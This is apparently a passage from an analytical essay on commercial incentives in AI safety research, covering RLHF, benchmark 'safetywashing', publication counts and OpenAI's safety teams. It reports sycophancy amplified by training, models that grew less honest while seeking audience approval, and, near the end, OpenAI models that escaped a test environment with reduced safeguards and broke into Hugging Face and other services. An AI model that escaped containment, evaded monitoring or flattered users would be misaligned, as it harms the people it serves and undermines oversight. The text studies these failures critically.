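$$r(\text{answer}) - \beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to that answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.23.

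Some restraint of this kind is necessary because the reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to what people have already compared. In one of the 2017 experiments, the researchers collected all the comparisons before training the system on the video game Pong. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues solved this by collecting new comparisons throughout training, while a drift penalty addresses the same problem by keeping the model close to familiar behaviour.

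### Product development in disguise

The best-known version of the commercial critique is Jessica Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment*. Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, writes that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". She points out that companies used focus groups to find out what customers like long before anyone called it human feedback.

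Dai makes two main arguments, the first about whose values the training uses. OpenAI and Anthropic both aimed for answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, which are sensible goals for a chatbot. Specifying values that would prevent a catastrophe is much harder, and dealing with real disagreement between people is harder than averaging their choices. Her second argument is that the training changes how a chatbot sounds more than what the underlying model can do. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both avoided slurs but described a shy, diligent girl with demanding parents.

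Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research are so well suited to building better products. But she thinks most people at OpenAI are sincerely interested in the work, and she doesn't want them to stop.

Commercial selection among safety ideas would explain why one of them became a product method. Around 2015, alignment researchers had several ideas, including formal descriptions of human values and systems designed to affect their surroundings as little as possible. A company selling a chatbot had a strong reason to fund the idea that improved chatbots and little reason to fund the others. OpenAI had nothing to sell when Christiano joined in 2017, which is evidence against the cruder theory that it invented RLHF as a product and called it safety.

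Some evidence suggests that alignment helps to sell models. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligned them with human values. Nobody had independently evaluated the claim. The method, Constitutional AI, replaces many of the human judgements in RLHF with judgements by an AI system that follows written principles.

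Smart and colleagues also read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use people's preferences instead. This supports Dai's point about whose values count, but their sample exaggerates the pattern because they collected papers that cited four well-known works, including the 2017 preference paper and the InstructGPT paper. Researchers who build on RLHF tend to write about preferences. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by argument in *Helpful, harmless, honest*, finding shortcomings in all three of the usual goals named in the title.

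People who fear catastrophe have also criticized RLHF. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a forum essay, argues that the method brings catastrophe closer. According to the essay, RLHF makes AI more useful, so companies that adopt it get ahead and AI advances faster, while the training hides the models' faults. Dai, by contrast, thinks that RLHF does too little about catastrophe.

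### Christiano's defence and the replies

Christiano (2023) answered the safety critics in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT came out. He had left OpenAI in 2021. He never thought simple RLHF would be enough, since people can't always tell whether an AI system's action is good, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in where it would fail. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study its failures. More ambitious proposals need the same techniques. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges which is right.

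Christiano answered the commercial criticism by saying that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue. He said that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF on their own once it mattered. He guessed, with heavy caveats, that his work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He also conceded to critics that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that researchers should show which important failure their work addresses.

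A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled that anyone could write the post just after ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3, that OpenAI had let many more people try ChatGPT, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

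The two sides had little evidence to settle this. OpenAI had released one version of its model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the later one was only modestly better. Other commenters noted that the two might also differ in their training data. The first commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for hostile replies. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF might be what makes a chatbot saleable, but Microsoft may also just have trained its chatbot badly.

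Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on their disagreement. The commenter estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano found an effect of that size plausible. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen.

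Another reply to Christiano was that his work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something earlier and in a different way does make a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano's reply deals with the dilemma, but his defence against the safety critics supports Dai's argument. The more certain it is that companies would have adopted RLHF for commercial reasons, the less Christiano is to blame for speeding them up, and the harder it is to count their later spending on RLHF as a sacrifice for safety.

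### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Dai's suspicion that alignment work mostly improves products is partly testable. If safety tests mostly reward general ability, a company can build a more capable model and report its higher scores as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures how many tests allow it.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between the models. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation. Llama 3 70B, a strong open model at the time, scored 4.58, and a very small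 Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models, if no two models tie and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 in safety. Only the last two swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. If their safety ranks are instead 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, and the correlation is $1 - 156/120 = -0.3$. A developer could climb the first safety ranking just by making its model more capable, but not the second.

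These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | hard science questions, used in research on oversight | 0.78 |
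| Chatbot Arena | winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

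For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly follow capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to RLHF because they measure human preference, which RLHF trains for. Their high correlations with capability support Dai's view, since people evidently prefer more capable assistants.

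Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why researchers and companies present capability as safety. Work by a well-known safety researcher is automatically labeled safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their projects in terms that appeal to grantmakers. The correlations don't measure how often any of this happens. In one example from the paper, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test as a measure of safety, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

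Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has his own views about which research deserves money. But Hendrycks had helped to create ETHICS, which did badly in the comparison, so the study also reflected badly on his own work. A bigger limitation is that the study only covers models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise researchers to recheck the correlations as training methods change.

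### What a high correlation leaves open

A high correlation doesn't show that safety work is worthless, because it compares models with one another, not with the same models without that work. Suppose five models would score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a truthfulness test without safety training, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 with it. If the more capable models score higher, the rank correlation with capability is 1 in both cases, even though the training added 20 points to every model. This matters for the 2024 results because developers had already trained all the chat models to follow instructions. Ren and colleagues also tested raw models and found a somewhat weaker correlation of 0.64 on MT-Bench, with some of the best raw models ahead of many chat models. So capability explains a good deal of the score even without chat training, but this result doesn't measure how much the training adds to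 any one model.

The Brier score measures calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so it can hardly show which company's model is better calibrated. Researchers can still use it to see which of two techniques works better on the same model.

A property that improves with capability may be valuable too. A truthful medical chatbot is safer than one that repeats old wives' tales, whatever made it truthful. But if truthfulness will improve anyway as models grow, a donor who wants to make a difference should probably fund something else. This is the main practical lesson that Ren and colleagues draw, and it directs attention to the bottom of the table, where larger models did worse. (The result for biological weapons is unsurprising, since that benchmark counts knowledge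 as danger.)

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the clearest case of conflict between pleasing users and serving them well. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lists the trade-off between user-friendliness and deception among the method's neglected problems.

RLHF can turn a slight human weakness into a strong habit. Suppose that people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. By the preference formula, the flattering answer gets a score about 0.41 higher. Suppose also that the original model flatters half the time and that $\beta$ is 0.1. If training fully maximises the score minus the penalty, it multiplies the odds of flattery by

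$$e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 58,$$

and the model ends up flattering about 98% of the time. With a penalty ten times as strong, it would flatter 60% of the time, just as often as people choose flattery. (The figures are invented.)

RLHF isn't the only cause, however. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation for raw models (−0.66) as for chat models. Larger raw models may be better at picking up a user's opinion and continuing with text that agrees with it.

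El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns only from its audience's approval. They had two small open models from the Qwen and Llama families write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A third AI model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions, and in one variant on the audience's reasons as well. This method is simpler than RLHF because it has no separate reward model, but it also rewards approval. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

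Harmful content, which included false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The table gives five results from the variant that used the audience's reasons. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain with audience | Share of messages with false claims |
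|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |

Qwen's social media posts were the clearest case of approval rising as honesty fell. But success did not consistently come at the expense of honesty, as the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and hardly sold better, while Llama's posts won more approval and contained fewer falsehoods. The audience was also artificial, although El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. A developer that also penalised false claims during training might get a different result.

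OpenAI ran into the problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users found that it praised absurd business plans and approved of people's decisions to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trial users had liked the new version, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Commercial pressure probably contributed to both the release and the withdrawal, since a chatbot that flatters everyone may keep its users longer, but public ridicule is bad for business. A version that flattered users more mildly might have kept its high ratings without attracting ridicule, and OpenAI would have had much less reason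 to withdraw it.

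## What published AI safety research studies

Counts of published papers show roughly what the field as a whole works on, whereas the history of human feedback covers only one safety method among many. If fear of catastrophe drives the field, much of its published work should deal with catastrophe. If commercial interest determines what companies study, they should publish many papers on subjects that improve their products and few on subjects that embarrass them.

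### How much of it is about catastrophe

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk. They searched the academic indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as design, training or deletion. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. Tracing citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, added 117 more. They kept 383 papers after excluding those that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

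Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers by the risk each one addressed and found eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors that an AI system makes because its data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The second most common was lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included papers that discuss existential risk directly and work on AI agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft and nuclear power stations reliable.

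The search terms partly explain the result. Statisticians often call methods that tolerate bad data "robust", so a search for that word will find many papers about bad data. Requiring papers to give safety as a motive removes some of these, but probably not all. The search also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The study is still good evidence against the claim that all safety research is about extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the community that Ahmed and her colleagues described, because it leaves out much of that community's writing.

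A paper's subject also doesn't show why its author chose it. Someone who fears superintelligence may study blurred photographs because she can work on that problem now.

### One set of papers, two definitions

A small invented example shows how much depends on the definition of "safety". Suppose that researchers publish 30 papers on these subjects:

| Subject | Papers by companies | Papers by universities |
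|---|---|---|
| AI systems that deceive people or seek power | 6 | 2 |
| Chatbots that ignore instructions | 3 | 1 |
| Errors on noisy or unusual data | 2 | 8 |
| Bias and privacy | 1 | 7 |

Conclusions about the field depend on whether "AI safety" means only alignment or every kind of harm. Of the 12 alignment papers in the first two rows, 8 (67%) concern AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and companies wrote 9 (75%). If every kind of harm counts, all 30 papers are included. The same 8 papers are then only 27% of the total, and universities wrote 18 (60%). Two people could therefore both count correctly and still disagree about whether fear of rogue AI dominates the field and whether companies or universities run it.

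In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the broad definition, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They compare it with two others, one that limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They judge each definition by how well it explains what existing safety research has in common and how much it would reduce harm if researchers and governments adopted it.

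Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophic definition explains existing research poorly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on current models and could help prevent small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. The engineering definition leaves out other work that clearly belongs, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power. They also say that either definition would hinder efforts to reduce harm, because the field would pass over some useful projects without considering their merits and some experts would be kept out of political debate. They want companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

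They anticipate the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe, and answer that work on catastrophe would still come first if it turned out to prevent the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. This assumes that people can compare such different projects fairly. The dispute over expected value shows that people have no agreed way to weigh fewer biased hiring decisions against a slightly smaller chance of extinction. Someone who thinks catastrophe is both likely and hard to measure has a reason to want a separate field for it, so that work on it isn't always ranked below work on harms that are easier to count. But this only supports having specialists in catastrophe, who could hold their own conferences without reserving the word "safety" for their work.

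The choice of definition has practical effects in politics. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A hiring program that rejects women could satisfy the bill but not the blueprint. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share without agreeing on its exact meaning. This helps them cooperate but also lets them misunderstand one another.

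### Safety and ethics as separate circles

Other researchers treat safety and ethics as two fields and ask how far apart they are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

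By this count the two fields are about the same size, which doesn't suggest that safety has crowded ethics out of the conferences. But the choice of conferences raised the count of ethics papers. Two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and supplied 1,349 of the papers, while one on secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112. The safety papers were not all about catastrophe, since the search terms included "interpretability", "human feedback" and "testing". The rise in safety papers that Silva found also covers a broad range of work.

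Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by linking any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field. Random pairing among the 1,233 authors who wrote only on safety and the 1,003 who wrote only on ethics would have produced about 51%.

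The separation is real, but 83.1% may exaggerate it. More than half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, with terms from both fields. For safety alone the share of links within the field was 73.5%, and for ethics it was 68.2%. These figures imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the two, and

$$\frac{2.8 + 2.1}{2.8 + 2.1 + 1} \approx 83\%.$$

This matches the overall result without a separate group for mixed authors, who are the people most likely to connect the two fields. So the calculation apparently either leaves them out or assigns each to one side.

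Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. Among pairs of ethics authors, 15.0% were connected. Ethics researchers are thus slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers, which doesn't fit well with the idea of two closed camps.

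Most specialties look closed by such measures. People who work on machine translation probably write few papers with people who work on computer vision, and people don't consider that a schism. Without comparing safety and ethics with other pairs of fields, we can't tell from the network whether they are unusually far apart. The network also doesn't measure whether either side reads the other's work.

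### What companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) test the commercial claim most directly in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. This narrow definition excludes most work on bias. They put each paper into one category and considered how research in that category would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

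| Subject | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Yes, directly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, by helping developers understand their models |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes, where errors are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Perhaps a little |
| Power-seeking | 3 | No, and some remedies would limit what AI can do |
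| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Not soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Hardly |
| Deliberately misaligned models built for study | 1 | Hardly |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Yes |

Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on how to use an AI system safely when it may be working against its developer. This topic, power-seeking, and deliberately misaligned models are the areas most closely tied to fear of rogue AI, and together they account for 4 of the 80 papers. Another 31 are about human feedback. If fear determined what these companies study, we would expect the counts to be closer to the reverse.

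Usefulness doesn't explain everything in the table. Honest models would be easy to sell, yet there were only three papers on honesty. Interpretability comes second, although customers rarely notice it. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's history and values more than any general incentive. The table shows no papers on interacting systems partly because the search missed relevant work by Google DeepMind. The count for power-seeking may be low because the models of 2022 to 2024 were poor at pursuing long-term plans and gave researchers little to study. Models have become far more capable since July 2024, so the balance of research may have changed.

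Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 9,439 papers on generative AI by authors at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. The papers were published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 of them, with help from language models, as safety and reliability research, a category that included ethics and bias. They divided credit for joint papers by share of authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got half a paper.

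By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues say that only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias. They also searched all the papers for words connected with eight sensitive subjects, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The totals are close, but the mix of subjects differs. The table gives papers per 1,000, calculated from their counts.

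| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did and about misinformation roughly a third as often. The commercial claim predicts this, since customers complain when they get wrong answers but not when a model helps them mislead voters. The gap in medicine is weaker evidence because some of these universities have medical schools. The search was also crude, since it counted any paper that mentioned hospitals or clinicians in its title or abstract, and only 26% of the medical papers were safety research.

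On persuasion and flattery there is hardly any difference. Both groups neglected the subject, and none of their papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families have sued Character.ai, a chatbot company, over harm to teenagers. Universities have no chatbot to protect, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point to access. Only the companies have records of how people use their products, and outsiders can't easily study what they can't see. If so, companies influence academic research by keeping data to themselves, even when they pay for none of it. (Strauss and colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project and recommend opening such records to researchers, so the finding suits them too.)

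They blame the gaps on commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, but their counts don't test either explanation. Both would lead a company to publish a lot about alignment, which they define to include making AI functional and helpful as well as preventing it from seeking power. The earlier count by Delaney and colleagues separates the two explanations better, and it favours the commercial one.

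### Preventing failure and choosing a purpose

Some critics object to the purpose of safety research, whatever its subject. They argue that researchers ask how to stop AI from doing something wrong but seldom ask what AI should do or who should decide. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Wang asks "safety for whom?" and points out that automated systems can harm poor people and minorities while working as their designers intended. For example, a program that officials use to save money can wrongly cut off people's benefits while remaining under the officials' control. Wang wants the public to have more say in whether and where AI is used.

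The usual reply is that safety engineering is meant to prevent failure, and that nobody criticises aircraft inspectors for having no opinion on where the passengers should go. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this division of labour. They place research on human flourishing, such as work on how AI might allow new forms of political representation, outside AI safety, along with many questions about power and legitimacy. They don't consider this work less important. Their definition of AI safety does cover the benefits program, because it includes all harm from AI systems, intended or not. Roytburg and Miller add an engineer's complaint about the other side, that people who train models often can't tell from a call for justice what they should build.

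The reply works well for research on noisy data or hacking, where almost everyone agrees on what counts as failure. It works less well for research on human feedback, the largest category in the companies' own publications. Unlike an aircraft inspector, who doesn't choose where the plane goes, an alignment researcher helps choose what a model is trained to do, and so has to address Jessica Dai's question about whose values the training uses.

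A focus on prevention doesn't show that fear shaped the field. Bridge engineers also concentrate on collapse, without believing that the world is about to end. AI safety took its name and many of its methods from safety engineering, so we would expect it to focus on prevention whether or not its members expected a catastrophe.

### Work that leaves no paper

All these counts miss research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues say a company may not publish a result because it could help competitors or teach attackers how to get past a safeguard, or because no one wants to spend a month writing it up. They think work on robustness is especially likely to stay private. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Their count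 also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, so it misses some safety work that companies do make public.

Secrecy can mislead outsiders about what a company's safety research covers. In an invented example, a company carries out 40 safety studies that would improve its products and 10 on catastrophe. It publishes a quarter of the product studies, because rivals could use them, and 80% of the catastrophe studies. Outsiders see 10 papers on products and 8 on catastrophe, and conclude that 44% of the company's safety research concerns catastrophe, when the true share is 20%. Suppressing alarming results would distort the record in the other direction, and former OpenAI employees' descriptions of how the company vetted papers suggest that this happens too.

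Projects that never got money leave even less trace. If donors have steered researchers away from a subject, the papers on it don't exist, and a count of published papers can't show whether funders rejected the subject or nobody found it interesting. Records of rejected grant applications would help, but funders seldom release them, and they would still omit researchers who never applied because they guessed the funder wanted something else.

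## OpenAI's safety teams, testing time and training pauses, 2023 to 2026

Published papers show what a company's safety staff study, but not how much influence they have. Better evidence would be how much computing power they get, how long they can test a model before it goes on sale, and how often they stop a release. Companies seldom disclose any of this. OpenAI has revealed more than most, though rarely by choice. In 2023 it made a public promise about computing power, which people who knew the work later said it had not kept. In 2026 its AI agents attacked another company, and it had to explain how it supervised them.

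### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort a fifth of the company's computing power at the time, "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

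Ten months later, Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to a summary in Quartz. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Quartz's request for comment. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

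Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it had promised. The full sentence in OpenAI's announcement spread the 20% "over the next four years" and gave it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 300 a year later (both figures are invented). The promise then has at least three readings:

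| What the 20% is a share of | Units per year | Share of OpenAI's total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All its capacity, as it grows | 60 | 20% |
| Its July 2023 capacity, in each of the four years | 20 | 6.7% |
| One year's use of its July 2023 capacity, divided over four years | 5 | 1.7% |

A share of 1% to 2% fits only the least generous reading of the promise, and few people read it that way. BTW Media, for example, wrote that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, and a researcher deciding whether to join would hardly have guessed that the figure might mean less than 2%. OpenAI could still say that other teams' work counted towards the total. Outsiders can't check this, so nobody can prove that the promise was broken, and a company risks little by making one like it.

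### Why Leike left, and who followed

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved their team and folded its work into other research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier, so he had other reasons to go. Leike said publicly that he left because OpenAI had not given the team enough resources or enough say over the company's work, according to Palazzolo's summary in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

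Altman thanked Leike and said he was right that the company had a lot more to do. A day later Altman and Greg Brockman added that nobody had a proven method for making such systems safe, and that it was fine if higher safety standards delayed releases. Neither reply included how much computing power the team had received.

Every research team at OpenAI wanted more chips than it got, so a manager's complaint about resources is weak evidence by itself. Leike's complaint is stronger evidence because OpenAI had promised his team a specific amount of computing power, and because other people told reporters the same thing. He gave up a senior position to say it, although he soon joined Anthropic, a rival that benefits when people think OpenAI is careless.

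In August 2024 Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself left in protest. In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment group and described this as routine reorganisation.

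Team closures alone don't show that a company has weakened its safety work. The company may have moved safety researchers closer to the people who build its models, which might give them more influence, or scattered them so that nobody speaks for them, and it is hard to tell which from outside. *The OpenAI Files*, a report that two non-profit watchdogs published in June 2025, doesn't settle which happened at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), it draws on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, so much of it repeats earlier testimony.

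OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute for independent safety research. That is about a thirteenth of what Coefficient Giving spends on AI grants in a year. When it announced the grant, OpenAI argued that frontier developers are best placed to do alignment work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. This is probably true, and it makes the dispute over the 20% more important, because if only the companies can do certain research, nobody else will do it when they give it too little computing power.

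### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers days instead of months to look for dangers in a new model. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. One person testing o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 recalled that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

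OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time. If a hundred known tricks for getting bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot take a person a week to try, a program may try them in an hour. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought of, because somebody has to notice a danger before anyone can write a test for it. That same month, for example, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a specific test for flattery.

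People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI was in a hurry because of competition. The dates are consistent with the claim about market pressure. OpenAI had no close rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had several by 2025. However, o3 was one of many models OpenAI released in quick succession, each a smaller step than GPT-4 had been, and a smaller step may need less testing. The testers' complaint is better evidence than the number of days, because they knew what they had not had time to try.

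Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of abandoning its charitable mission, has put some insiders under oath. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described the days after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, a member of the board, had said that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, but that he hadn't thought so then. OpenAI's structure allowed the board to put the mission ahead of the business, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Altman was back within five days. Even a director who feared superintelligence enough to lead a team against it did not want to use the power in full. (Sutskever now runs a rival company, though on this point his testimony doesn't obviously serve it.)

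### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped the controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal-only research model and said the models were running with reduced safeguards.

Testers have a good reason to reduce some safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its best models and their main training runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards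 it already used for customers would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI therefore had the means to stop its agents and had not applied them. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models, and estimates the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, a team that used to run 100 experiments can then run only

$$\frac{100}{1.2} \approx 83.$$

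A company trying to stay ahead of its rivals has an obvious reason to avoid losing a sixth of its experiments. OpenAI may also have misjudged where the danger was. Either way, it accepted that loss for its internal tests only after the attack.

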